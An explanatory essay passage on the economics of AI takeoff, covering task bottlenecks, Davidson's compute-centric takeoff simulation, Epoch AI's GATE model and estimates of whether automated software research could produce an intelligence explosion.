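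Aghion and his colleagues also considered an economy in which machines do all the research while people still produce the goods. Growth still slows in this case if φ is negative, as it seems to be for the economy as a whole. Davidson's main reply was that automated researchers would also work out how to automate production. That is plausible, but it assumes that the remaining tasks are hard to automate only because too little research has been done.

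How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, usually written σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below one, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if machines provide unlimited amounts of all but a fraction f of the tasks, total output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). If a tenth of the tasks remain and σ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. An economy growing at 30% a year would take about 17 or 18 years to grow that much, so growth would be explosive if automation happened faster than that.

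With less favorable numbers, output rises much less. If a quarter of the tasks remain and σ is one-third, it rises only eightfold, and growth would be explosive only if that rise happened within about eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu agreed that such values could well prevent an explosion but considered them unlikely, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the substitution between capital and labor in the American economy. But substitution between individual tasks is a different quantity and could well be lower.

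They also acknowledged that machines can do only a limited amount of work. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers. Even a 10,000-fold increase in output would not be explosive growth if it were spread evenly over 80 years. But they expected the increase to be uneven, because each task that machines take over removes a bottleneck, and removing the last bottlenecks raises output the most. Automation at a steady pace would therefore bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end.

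### Weak links

Charles Jones has since developed the bottleneck argument with Christopher Tonetti, a Stanford colleague. They call essential tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they measured how much automation had contributed to American growth and used the results to project future growth. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change.

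They first considered machines that become infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and with σ at 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 2%. If machines took over cognitive work that accounts for a third of the economy, output would rise by just 18% with σ at 0.3, the value they preferred.

That last figure leaves out something important. Jones and Tonetti assumed that nothing else in the economy changed, so the people and equipment that the machines replaced did not move to other work. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula assumes that they all do. When the two formulas are applied to the same cases, with every task starting at an equal share of costs, the gap is large:

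| Share of tasks automated | σ | Output if replaced workers and equipment stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| One-third | 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| Nine-tenths | 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| Nine-tenths | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Neither assumption is realistic, since a programmer cannot become an electrician overnight, but few people stay idle forever. The truth is probably closer to the lower figures over a few years and to the higher ones over a few decades. In all of these cases, automating a third of the economy would not cause explosive growth.

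Jones and Tonetti's projections do let workers move. Machines gradually take over tasks in production and research, and better ideas speed up the process. In one scenario, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

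Even in the slow scenario, growth could eventually become very fast. As in the simple model, growth explodes if total feedback exceeds one. Jones and Tonetti estimate this feedback at 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. With population growing by 1% a year, feedback of 0.95 would eventually raise growth to 19% a year, although getting there would take a very long time. With feedback of 0.9, growth would settle at 9%. A small error in the estimate therefore greatly changes the long-run forecast, but has much less effect on the forecast for the next few decades.

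The historical measurements are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks machines had taken over and when, which they called a "heroic measurement". They concluded that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

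The blogger Bayesian Investor, who had heard Jones speak, replied in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth would reach at least 30% by 2040, mainly because automation would come sooner than Jones assumed. The blogger gave the growth rate in Jones's fastest scenario for that year as 13%, somewhat above the figure in the March version of the paper. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traced most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links.

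In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) called it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would make growth accelerate, but he expected weak links to delay the large gains until machines had taken over the vast majority of those links. He pointed out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) endorsed this view of the medium term.

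The two sides therefore disagree mostly about timing. Both expect very fast growth if machines can do every essential task cheaply, and both expect growth to be limited if they can't. The weak-links argument is a good reason to doubt that impressive AI will quickly produce 30% growth, but a much weaker reason to rule out such growth later in the century. That depends on whether there will still be essential tasks that machines can't do, and past automation isn't enough evidence to tell.

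### A loop through the whole economy

In all these models, the feedback runs through the whole economy. People sell what machines produce, invest the proceeds in more machines and research, and then produce more. No single system improves itself, and none has to be more intelligent than a person. Davidson's imaginary robots only have to do human work at lower cost. The models therefore describe what Yudkowsky called an economic speedup, which he distinguished from an intelligence explosion.

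AI could also become very capable while economic growth stays slow. Jones noted that weak links might delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner, since damaging one link can be enough to break a chain. An AI far better than people at software engineering could help someone attack the financial system long before it had much effect on growth.

Davidson came closest to Good's argument when he discussed research on AI itself. His Open Philanthropy report cited estimates of φ of 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine learning software, compared with about −2 for the whole economy. If machines did all the research in a field, and their number grew in step with its technology, progress would accelerate whenever φ was above zero. AI systems could then multiply faster and faster, mainly through advances in the industries that make them, while ideas elsewhere remained hard to find.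 A shortage of computing power for experiments might slow this growth.

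## How does the compute-centric takeoff model work?

In his 2021 report, Davidson examined what would happen to economic growth once machines could do people's work, but he did not estimate how quickly machines would get there. To address that question, he built a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model for another Open Philanthropy report in 2023. The model tracks the computing power used to train AI, and from that calculates how many tasks machines can do and how much their work speeds up further progress. In the median result, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive work to all of it in about three years.

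The research organization Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a public version with inputs anyone can change.

### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors

The model extends Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's draft forecast, which gave transformative AI about even odds of arriving by 2050. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train such an AI with the algorithms of 2020. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Her estimates, based on comparisons with brains and evolution and on trends in machine learning, ranged very widely. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts her median at about 10^35 FLOP. The largest training run up to July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 30 billion times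 less.

This estimate rests on the assumption that even in 2020, researchers could have built the AI with enough computation and a few years to experiment with it. Better algorithms then only reduce the computation needed, and nobody has to discover a new kind of AI. Davidson kept this assumption but raised the median to 10^36 FLOP because his target was more demanding. He was forecasting AGI, which he defined as one AI system, or many working together, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

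Cotra projected three trends: spending on the largest training run, computation per dollar, and the efficiency of algorithms. In this projection, each at first doubles about every two and a half years, and spending growth slows to 3% a year once spending reaches 1% of American GDP. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculated that these trends together would take 11 to 15 years to multiply the effective size of training runs by 10,000.

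He made two main changes. In his model, chips and algorithms improve faster when people put more effort into research, instead of following a fixed trend. AI systems that fall short of AGI also do some of that research, so progress speeds up before AGI arrives.

### Where takeoff starts and ends

Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point when it could readily automate all of them. Most of the terms in this definition have special meanings.

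A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely, or that the human brain does. A plumber does cognitive work when inspecting a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not when turning the wrench. The model weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if using AI for it would be profitable and organizations that prioritized this could adapt their work within a year. "Automating" the task also requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

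AI at the starting point could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. World output was about $100 trillion, half of it went to workers, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Davidson admitted that the 20% figure was fairly arbitrary. He thought AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as driving, and might already have transformed the economy by the time it reached 50%.

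Davidson's takeoff ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, while Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about how long it takes to reach human level from AI that is weaker but already hugely useful. The three-year median therefore does not cover the stage that worried Bostrom most, which Davidson thought would probably take less than a year, mainly because of rapid progress in software.

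The definition also depends on what AI could do, whether or not people use it that way. Regulation or caution might keep capable systems out of most workplaces for years. Davidson called the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects "impact takeoff", and he trusted his forecasts of capabilities takeoff more. Nobody has a good way to measure what share of all cognitive tasks a given system could readily perform, so it would be hard to tell when takeoff, as he defined it, had started.

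### Effective compute

The model combines all progress in training AI into one number, the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Software here means the efficiency of training algorithms relative to 2020. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the computation, software has doubled, which has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

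Effective compute is the product of the three quantities, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and software at 40%, which means effective compute grows at 110% a year. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective compute after t years is e^(1.1t) times the starting amount. A millionfold increase takes about 12.6 years.

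A takeoff forecast therefore needs a distance and a speed. The distance, which Davidson called the effective FLOP gap, is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess was four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he found anything from one to eight plausible.

### Evidence for the gap

Nobody had trained either kind of AI, so Davidson had to estimate the gap from indirect evidence. He gave each consideration a weight from 1 to 5:

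| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to train AGI | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Limited abilities of AI in 2022 | Lowers that limit | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of task | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one kind of task | About 5 | 3 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | More than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across animal species | About 3 | 2 |
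| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |

Davidson thought that AI able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks would need at least 10^27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about 300 times the largest training run at the time. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap between the two can be at most nine orders of magnitude. If AGI needs much less, the gap must be smaller.

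The main reason to expect a large gap is that some tasks are far easier for AI than others. AI does well where there is plenty of data, where mistakes do little harm or where answers are easy to check. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of OpenAI's GPT language models on a set of benchmarks. In his extrapolation, the models passed 90% on the first benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less training computation than on the last. Davidson subtracted something for more efficient ways of scaling up models, then added two orders of magnitude because real jobs vary more than language tests do. He arrived at a gap of about five orders of magnitude.

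Training on long tasks could widen the gap further. Suppose AI can learn a fifth of all tasks from examples that take ten seconds each, while the rest require examples that take a month. Each month-long example then needs over 100,000 times as much computation as a ten-second one. Davidson gave this argument little weight because he doubted how useful the concept of example length was and whether the two kinds of AI would be trained so differently.

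Comparisons with brains suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% larger brain seems to go with about 4.5 more IQ points. If that rate held, a brain ten times as large would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ from 45 to 155. Training computation rises roughly with the square of a model's size, so the same improvement in AI would take about 100 times as much computation. Davidson called this a heroic extrapolation. It also treats intelligence as a single scale, which suits machines badly, since a pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and someone with an IQ of 45 can't.

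He gave more weight to the practical difficulty of automating part of a job. An AI that can write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan saves little time if someone has to write the plan first. AI might therefore become useful in most jobs only shortly before it could take them over completely, even if the underlying tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

Davidson's estimate of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these arguments. He lowers it to two or three if AGI needs only 10^30 FLOP and raises it to five or six if AGI needs 10^38 or more. His full range is a tenfold to a hundred-millionfold increase in effective compute.

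### One step of the simulation

The simulation moves forward in small steps of time. In each one, it does the following:

1. It multiplies software, FLOP per dollar and spending to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. It converts this number into a share of tasks. In the best-guess scenario, 10^32 FLOP at 2020 efficiency is enough for AI to perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10^36 is enough for all of them. The model interpolates between the two.
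3. It checks whether there is enough computing power to run the AI in place of the people who do those tasks. There almost always is.
4. It calculates how much people, machines and AI together produce in three areas: goods and services, hardware research, and software research.
5. It uses the research to improve chips and algorithms, and part of the economy's output to buy more chips.

The next training run is therefore larger, and AI can do more tasks in the next step. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the technical documentation, gives each of the three areas its own production function, which combines capital, labor and effective compute. The share of automated tasks determines how much of the work AI does. Labor and general productivity grow at rates set outside the model.

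Davidson modeled research with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings in efficiency, but requires as much new research as has ever been done. From past data, he estimated that each doubling of cumulative hardware research brings about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative software research brings about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative software research grows at 25% a year, software efficiency grows at about 31% a year and doubles every 2.2 years.

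Of the two figures, the software one is much less certain. Measurements in particular fields mostly showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one or two years, but Davidson, like Cotra, assumed a doubling every two and a half years for the kind of training that leads to AGI. He called his estimate of past spending on software research "shaky".

In the model, investment grows faster once AI can automate a certain share of tasks, because people then "wake up" to its economic potential. After that, the labor and capital that go into hardware research grow at about 17% a year instead of 4%, while growth in human labor for software research rises only from 20% to 25%. Total spending on AI chips doubles every three years, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. The model does not include companies that choose these investments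 to make a profit.

The main text of Davidson's summary puts the wake-up threshold at 6% of tasks, but a footnote puts it at 3%. He called 6% his current best guess, so he probably used that value. In either case, investment begins to surge before takeoff. With a lower threshold, the surge would start earlier, and more of it would have happened by the time AI could automate 20% of tasks. In the published *Monte Carlo analysis* of the model, the median wake-up date is in 2036 and the median date for 20% automation is in 2038.

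### How much automation speeds up research

Suppose that AI takes over a share x of the tasks in some area. Davidson calculated a lower and an upper limit for the immediate effect on output:

1/(1−x) ≤ increase in output ≤ 1/(1−x)^3

If AI automates half the tasks in an area, the people who used to do them move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as much human labor. If AI does just enough to keep pace, output doubles, which is the lower limit. If AI is so cheap and plentiful that its tasks no longer limit output, output rises by up to another factor of four, to eight times its original level. This is the upper limit because the work that people still do becomes the bottleneck.

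| Share of tasks automated | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The exponent of three depends on how easily one task can make up for another. Davidson's best guess corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, which gives the same formula for the upper limit that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the whole economy. With an elasticity of one-half, the exponent would be two, and automating 75% of tasks would raise output at most 16 times. Davidson described his evidence on the strength of these bottlenecks as only weakly relevant.

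The same formula applies to research, where "output" means the amount of useful research work done in a year. If AI and rising investment each double that output, it quadruples. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The simulation accounts for this but the table does not, so the table overstates how much faster technology improves over a longer period.

The model also includes tasks that only physical equipment can do. Davidson guessed that if unlimited AGIs did all cognitive work but nobody built more machinery, economic output would rise only about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. He called these figures a "wild guess", and a footnote in the full report gives fourfold for output. In software research, the equivalent of machinery is the computing power needed for experiments.

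AI research is probably easier to automate than the average job, because much of it is programming and researchers can adopt new tools quickly. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it may already be able to automate 40% of tasks in AI research. In that case, progress would be fast from the start of takeoff.

### From eight years to three

Davidson arrived at his median in stages, starting with a simple calculation in which AI does none of the research. After the wake-up, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips, growth falls to about 0.4. The bigger share accounts for about one of the four orders of magnitude. The other three, at 0.4 a year, take seven and a half years, which Davidson rounded to eight.

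With AI's contribution switched off, the Full Takeoff Model gives about 12 years. The model includes obstacles that the simple calculation leaves out. For instance, new chip designs take time to reach production, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research because people get in one another's way.

When AI contributes to research and the economy, the 12 years shrink to about five. Davidson found that a very simple model gives almost the same reduction. In this model, u is the share of tasks that machines can't yet do. Without help from AI, u falls at a constant speed of one unit per period, so going from 0.8 to zero takes 0.8 periods. With help, the speed is 1/u, the lower limit in the formula for automation. The time needed is the integral of u from zero to 0.8, or 0.8²/2 = 0.32 periods. That is 2.5 times as fast, which cuts 12 years to 4.8.

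The close match is partly luck, because the simple model leaves out both the larger gains from plentiful AI labor and the growing difficulty of research, which have opposite effects. It still shows why most of the time saved comes near the end. Going from 20% to 60% automation takes 0.24 periods, and going from 60% to 100% takes only 0.08.

The five-year figure uses a single best guess for every input. Davidson and Epoch AI then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For most inputs, half the draws fell between a conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and an aggressive value. They drew the computation needed for AGI from Cotra's distribution, with small adjustments.

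Some combinations of inputs wrongly implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Davidson redrew the other inputs in those cases. This lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, because a large gap is impossible when AGI is easy to train. The median takeoff time fell to about four years, and then to about three after allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

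### The range of results

The simulations give a wide range of takeoff lengths, in years:

| Percentile | Whole economy | AI research tasks | Whole economy, if AGI needs less computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 28.0 | 30.7 | 20.0 |

These figures cover only the simulations in which AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100 (89% of simulations in the main analysis). The last column uses a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, a hundred thousand times lower than Davidson's.

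Takeoff is longer for AI research tasks because it starts earlier. AI can often do 20% of research tasks well before it can do 20% of all tasks, but it reaches 100% of both at about the same time.

The median date for full automation of cognitive work is 2043, with a 10% chance that it comes before late 2029 and more than a 10% chance that it comes after 2100. With the lower training requirement, the median is about 2034. The technical documentation gives slightly different medians, 2045 for AGI and 3.6 years for takeoff, perhaps because it describes another version of the inputs. The difference is much smaller than the spread of the results.

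Economic growth also accelerates in the simulations. Ten years before full automation, gross world product doubles every 21 years at the median. Five years before, it doubles every 8.4 years, and one year before, every 0.7 years. Davidson thought these rates were too fast because the model assumes people put AI to work as soon as it is ready.

Paul Christiano used a different test, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The simulations gave a slow takeoff in this sense a 74% probability, so a takeoff can be slow by Christiano's test and still take only three years by Davidson's measure.

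Davidson adjusted the model's results to reach his own forecast. He thought delays in deploying AI, retraining workers and gathering data would make takeoff somewhat longer. He also gave some probability to a sudden jump, which the model can't produce because it assumes that AI improves smoothly with effective compute. His median stayed at three years, but he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than three months at about 10% and of one shorter than a year at about 25%, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post introducing the report. He gave about a 20% chance to a takeoff lasting more than ten years.

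### The inputs that matter most

Davidson changed one input at a time to see how much each affected takeoff speed. The computation needed to train AGI had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap. The loss from having more researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research came next. The relative ease of automating AI research and the strength of bottlenecks mattered somewhat less.

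A low training requirement shortens takeoff in two ways. It limits the size of the gap, and it means takeoff starts while the largest training run still uses only a small share of the world's chips. Developers can then multiply the size of their runs in a year or two just by using more of the existing chips. This scale-up causes most of the simulated takeoffs that last under a year, sometimes with help from AI research that is already heavily automated.

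If the training requirement for AGI is fixed, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but brings AGI sooner, because AI becomes useful earlier and has more time to speed up research. This is one reason why Davidson's dates depend less on the training requirement than Cotra's do. When he raised the requirement from 10^33 to 10^39 FLOP and the gap from three to six orders of magnitude, AGI came 12 years later in his model, in 2050 instead of 2038. The corresponding date in Bio Anchors moved 19 years, from 2043 to 2062.

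In the full simulations, the median date for AGI is ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, even though both use the same distribution of training requirements. In his best-guess scenario, Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending.

Another influential input is how much developers can make up for less training by running a model for longer on each task. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a math problem and picking the best improved a model's results as much as making the model 30 times larger. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, by the time anyone can train AGI, there will be enough computing power to run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers might therefore use smaller models and run them for longer. Including this possibility brings the best-guess date forward by about five years.

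The model's outputs change easily because so many of its inputs are uncertain. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later attempt to update the model, moved full automation from about 2040 to about 2030 after raising the growth of effective compute and the share of AI research that machines could already do. The training requirement is especially troublesome because it matters most and the evidence for it is so indirect. The model is more useful for showing how its assumptions fit together than for forecasting dates. For example, if AI worth trillions of dollars a year arrives soon, and AGI doesn't need vastly more computation than that AI, decades are unlikely to pass between the two.

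### GATE

The wake-up was one of the least satisfactory parts of Davidson's model. He admitted making "hacky assumptions" about investment instead of working out what investors would want to do. Epoch AI addressed this in a new model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025).

GATE keeps the core of the earlier model. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and people invest some of that output in more AI. Hardware and software research still face diminishing returns, and tasks that AI can't do still limit total output.

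The biggest change in GATE is that a social planner decides how much to invest. This imaginary decision-maker divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time, with less weight on consumption in the distant future. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how AI will develop, so investment doesn't have to wait for people to recognize AI's potential. It can surge long before AI does much useful work, as soon as the expected gains justify giving up consumption today.

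In GATE, building chip factories and data centers quickly also costs more than building them gradually, which discourages the planner from building everything at once. Other limits come from energy, the heat that large-scale computing releases, and inputs such as land that investment can't increase. Some of these constraints could slow growth even after machines take over all human labor.

Davidson assumed that people whose tasks AI took over would move to other work immediately. Users of GATE can choose between this assumption and the opposite extreme, in which those workers never work again. As with Jones and Tonetti's calculations, the choice greatly affects how much output rises when AI has automated only some tasks.

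Two optional additions make the planner less perfect. In one, investors are unsure how much computation automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see what AI can do, so they might invest less at first than a planner who already knew the requirement. In the other, the planner overlooks some of the benefits of research, much as a company ignores the value of its discoveries to everyone else.

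GATE is simpler than the Full Takeoff Model in at least one respect, since it leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. It shares some of the older model's weaknesses. Neither includes data as a separate input, both reduce all algorithmic progress to a single number, and both use a fixed list of tasks, although people have always found new kinds of work.

GATE replaces Davidson's guesses about investment with a planner, to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how the AI market works. This makes the model more consistent, but not necessarily more realistic, because real investment comes from companies and governments that compete with one another and can't see the future. The model is therefore better at showing how much investment in AI would be worthwhile than at predicting how much there will be.

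## Could AI research on software alone produce an explosion?

In the economic models, the closest case to Good's argument is AI that improves its own algorithms while the stock of chips stays fixed. If progress then keeps accelerating, the result is what Davidson called a software-only singularity in 2023 and most later authors call a software intelligence explosion.

A software-only explosion could happen much faster than growth through the whole economy, because a developer can start using a better algorithm almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. In 2023, Davidson put the probability of a software-only explosion at about 65% and expected it to last for two to three orders of magnitude of software progress.

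### When each doubling comes faster

Suppose that AI already does all the research on its own software. Let S be the efficiency of the software and Q the total research effort so far. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times S doubles for each doubling of Q:

S = Q^r

On a fixed stock of chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each year is proportional to S. Each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are now twice as many AI researchers to do it. The doubling therefore takes

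2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^−(1−1/r)

times as long as the one before. In terms of the general growth equation, the feedback exponent B is 1 − 1/r, which is above zero whenever r is above one.

The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 53 months |
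| 1 | 100% | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 87% | 5.8 months |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 months |
| No limit | Approaches 50% | Approaches 2 months |

At Davidson's estimate of 1.25, software efficiency becomes infinite in the equation in less than eight months, but the first few doublings come only slightly faster than under steady exponential growth.

For any finite r above one, each doubling takes less time than the last, but more than half as long. In Yudkowsky's Moore's law example, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is the limiting case where ideas never get harder to find.

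This bound holds only while the rules of the loop stay the same. The *Takeoff speeds report* lists past doubling times for world output, including four consecutive doublings between 1100 and 1913 that each took about a third to a half as long as the one before. Davidson expected the doubling time to fall by a factor of three or four once or twice during the transition to advanced AI, and then by a factor of slightly less than two each time. In the simple software loop, the doubling time can fall by more than a factor of two only if something else changes, such as AI taking over research tasks that people used to do.

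### Estimating the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software in some field has improved with how fast the research effort has grown. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed the methods for doing this and tried them on several fields. They assumed that technology grows at the rate

g = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where A is the level of technology, I is the current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is below one, people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

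The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of research effort, which works if both have grown steadily for long enough. Otherwise the estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran each day grew by 23% a year, so the simple method gives an r of 2.4, which implies an explosion. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of the program's strength, they got 0.83, which implies a slowdown.

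They had much less data for the other kinds of software. For each kind, they started from deliberately vague assumptions and updated them on a single observation, the average rate of improvement over several years or decades. They measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
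| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that solve logical formulas) | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Only the range for satisfiability solvers lies entirely above one, and the evidence for it is thin. Erdil and colleagues based the solvers' rate of improvement on another paper's statement that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. Hardware efficiency had doubled about every two years, so they assumed that the algorithms had improved at the same rate.

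It is also unclear what to count as research effort. For chess, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone working on game-playing software. In a new field, the narrower group usually grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Counting people also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, the estimate overstates what extra researchers could achieve without it.

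More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity and the number of American researchers rose together so steadily that 67 yearly figures gave only about as much information as three would for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that running experiments is the best way to improve them.

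### The Forethought estimates

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware once AI had fully automated AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) then estimated how fast and how far such progress would go.

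They started with an r of 1.4, from the work by Erdil and colleagues on computer vision, and adjusted it in five steps:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and prompting, bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
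| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware on which to look for new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Earlier progress will already have used up some of the easy improvements | 1.2 |

Each step involves a good deal of judgment. The first, for example, doubles r because Davidson and Houlden counted a more capable AI as a larger number of copies. Experiments with small AI models suggested multiplying by about 1.7 and studies of human productivity by about 2.5, and they chose 2. When they counted only gains in running efficiency, they got an r of roughly 1 to 2. In their simulations they used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, and they thought progress had about a 60% chance of accelerating at first.

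Davidson and Houlden begin their simulations with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They used several methods to estimate how much this would speed up software research. Answers from five AI researchers implied a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked about the total and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of improvement separately. A simple economic formula gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have made some of the easier improvements.

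They also allowed for duplicated work and for the fixed supply of computing power. In their model, each doubling takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where p measures how much faster research goes when the number of AI researchers doubles. The formula derived earlier is the case where p equals one. Their median for p is 0.3, so with an r of 1.2 each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last. Whether progress accelerates still depends only on r, but a low p makes the acceleration weak.

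Finally, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software can improve only up to a limit. They estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years of learning, and supposed that training the first AI able to replace all human researchers would take 10^28 FLOP. Learning as efficiently as people would therefore cut the AI's training compute by four orders of magnitude. They guessed that still better algorithms and data could reduce it by another four to ten. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, they put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, and they assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches it.

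The simulations gave these probabilities for how much AI progress, measured at recent rates, a software-only explosion would compress into a short time:

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden's 60% estimate depends little on the feedback loop. They attributed half of recent AI progress to software and half to growing computing power. With hardware fixed, software therefore has to improve six times as fast as it recently has to produce three years of progress in one. In their distribution, the initial speed-up exceeds sixfold about 60% of the time, so the estimate would barely change if progress then continued at a constant pace. With every input at its median, their formula gives an initial eightfold speed-up, which grows by only about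 17% before progress begins to slow.

Feedback has a larger effect on the more extreme outcomes. Compressing three years of progress into four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. The initial speed-up is that large only about 20% of the time, but progress is compressed this much in about 40% of the simulations.

Davidson and Houlden tried two variations of the model. In the first, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs, so that retraining doesn't delay progress. This hardly changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually for several years before it can replace all human researchers. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose to 32%, probably because this version starts with a higher r and a more distant limit. They called the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the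 specific numbers.

### From AGI to superintelligence

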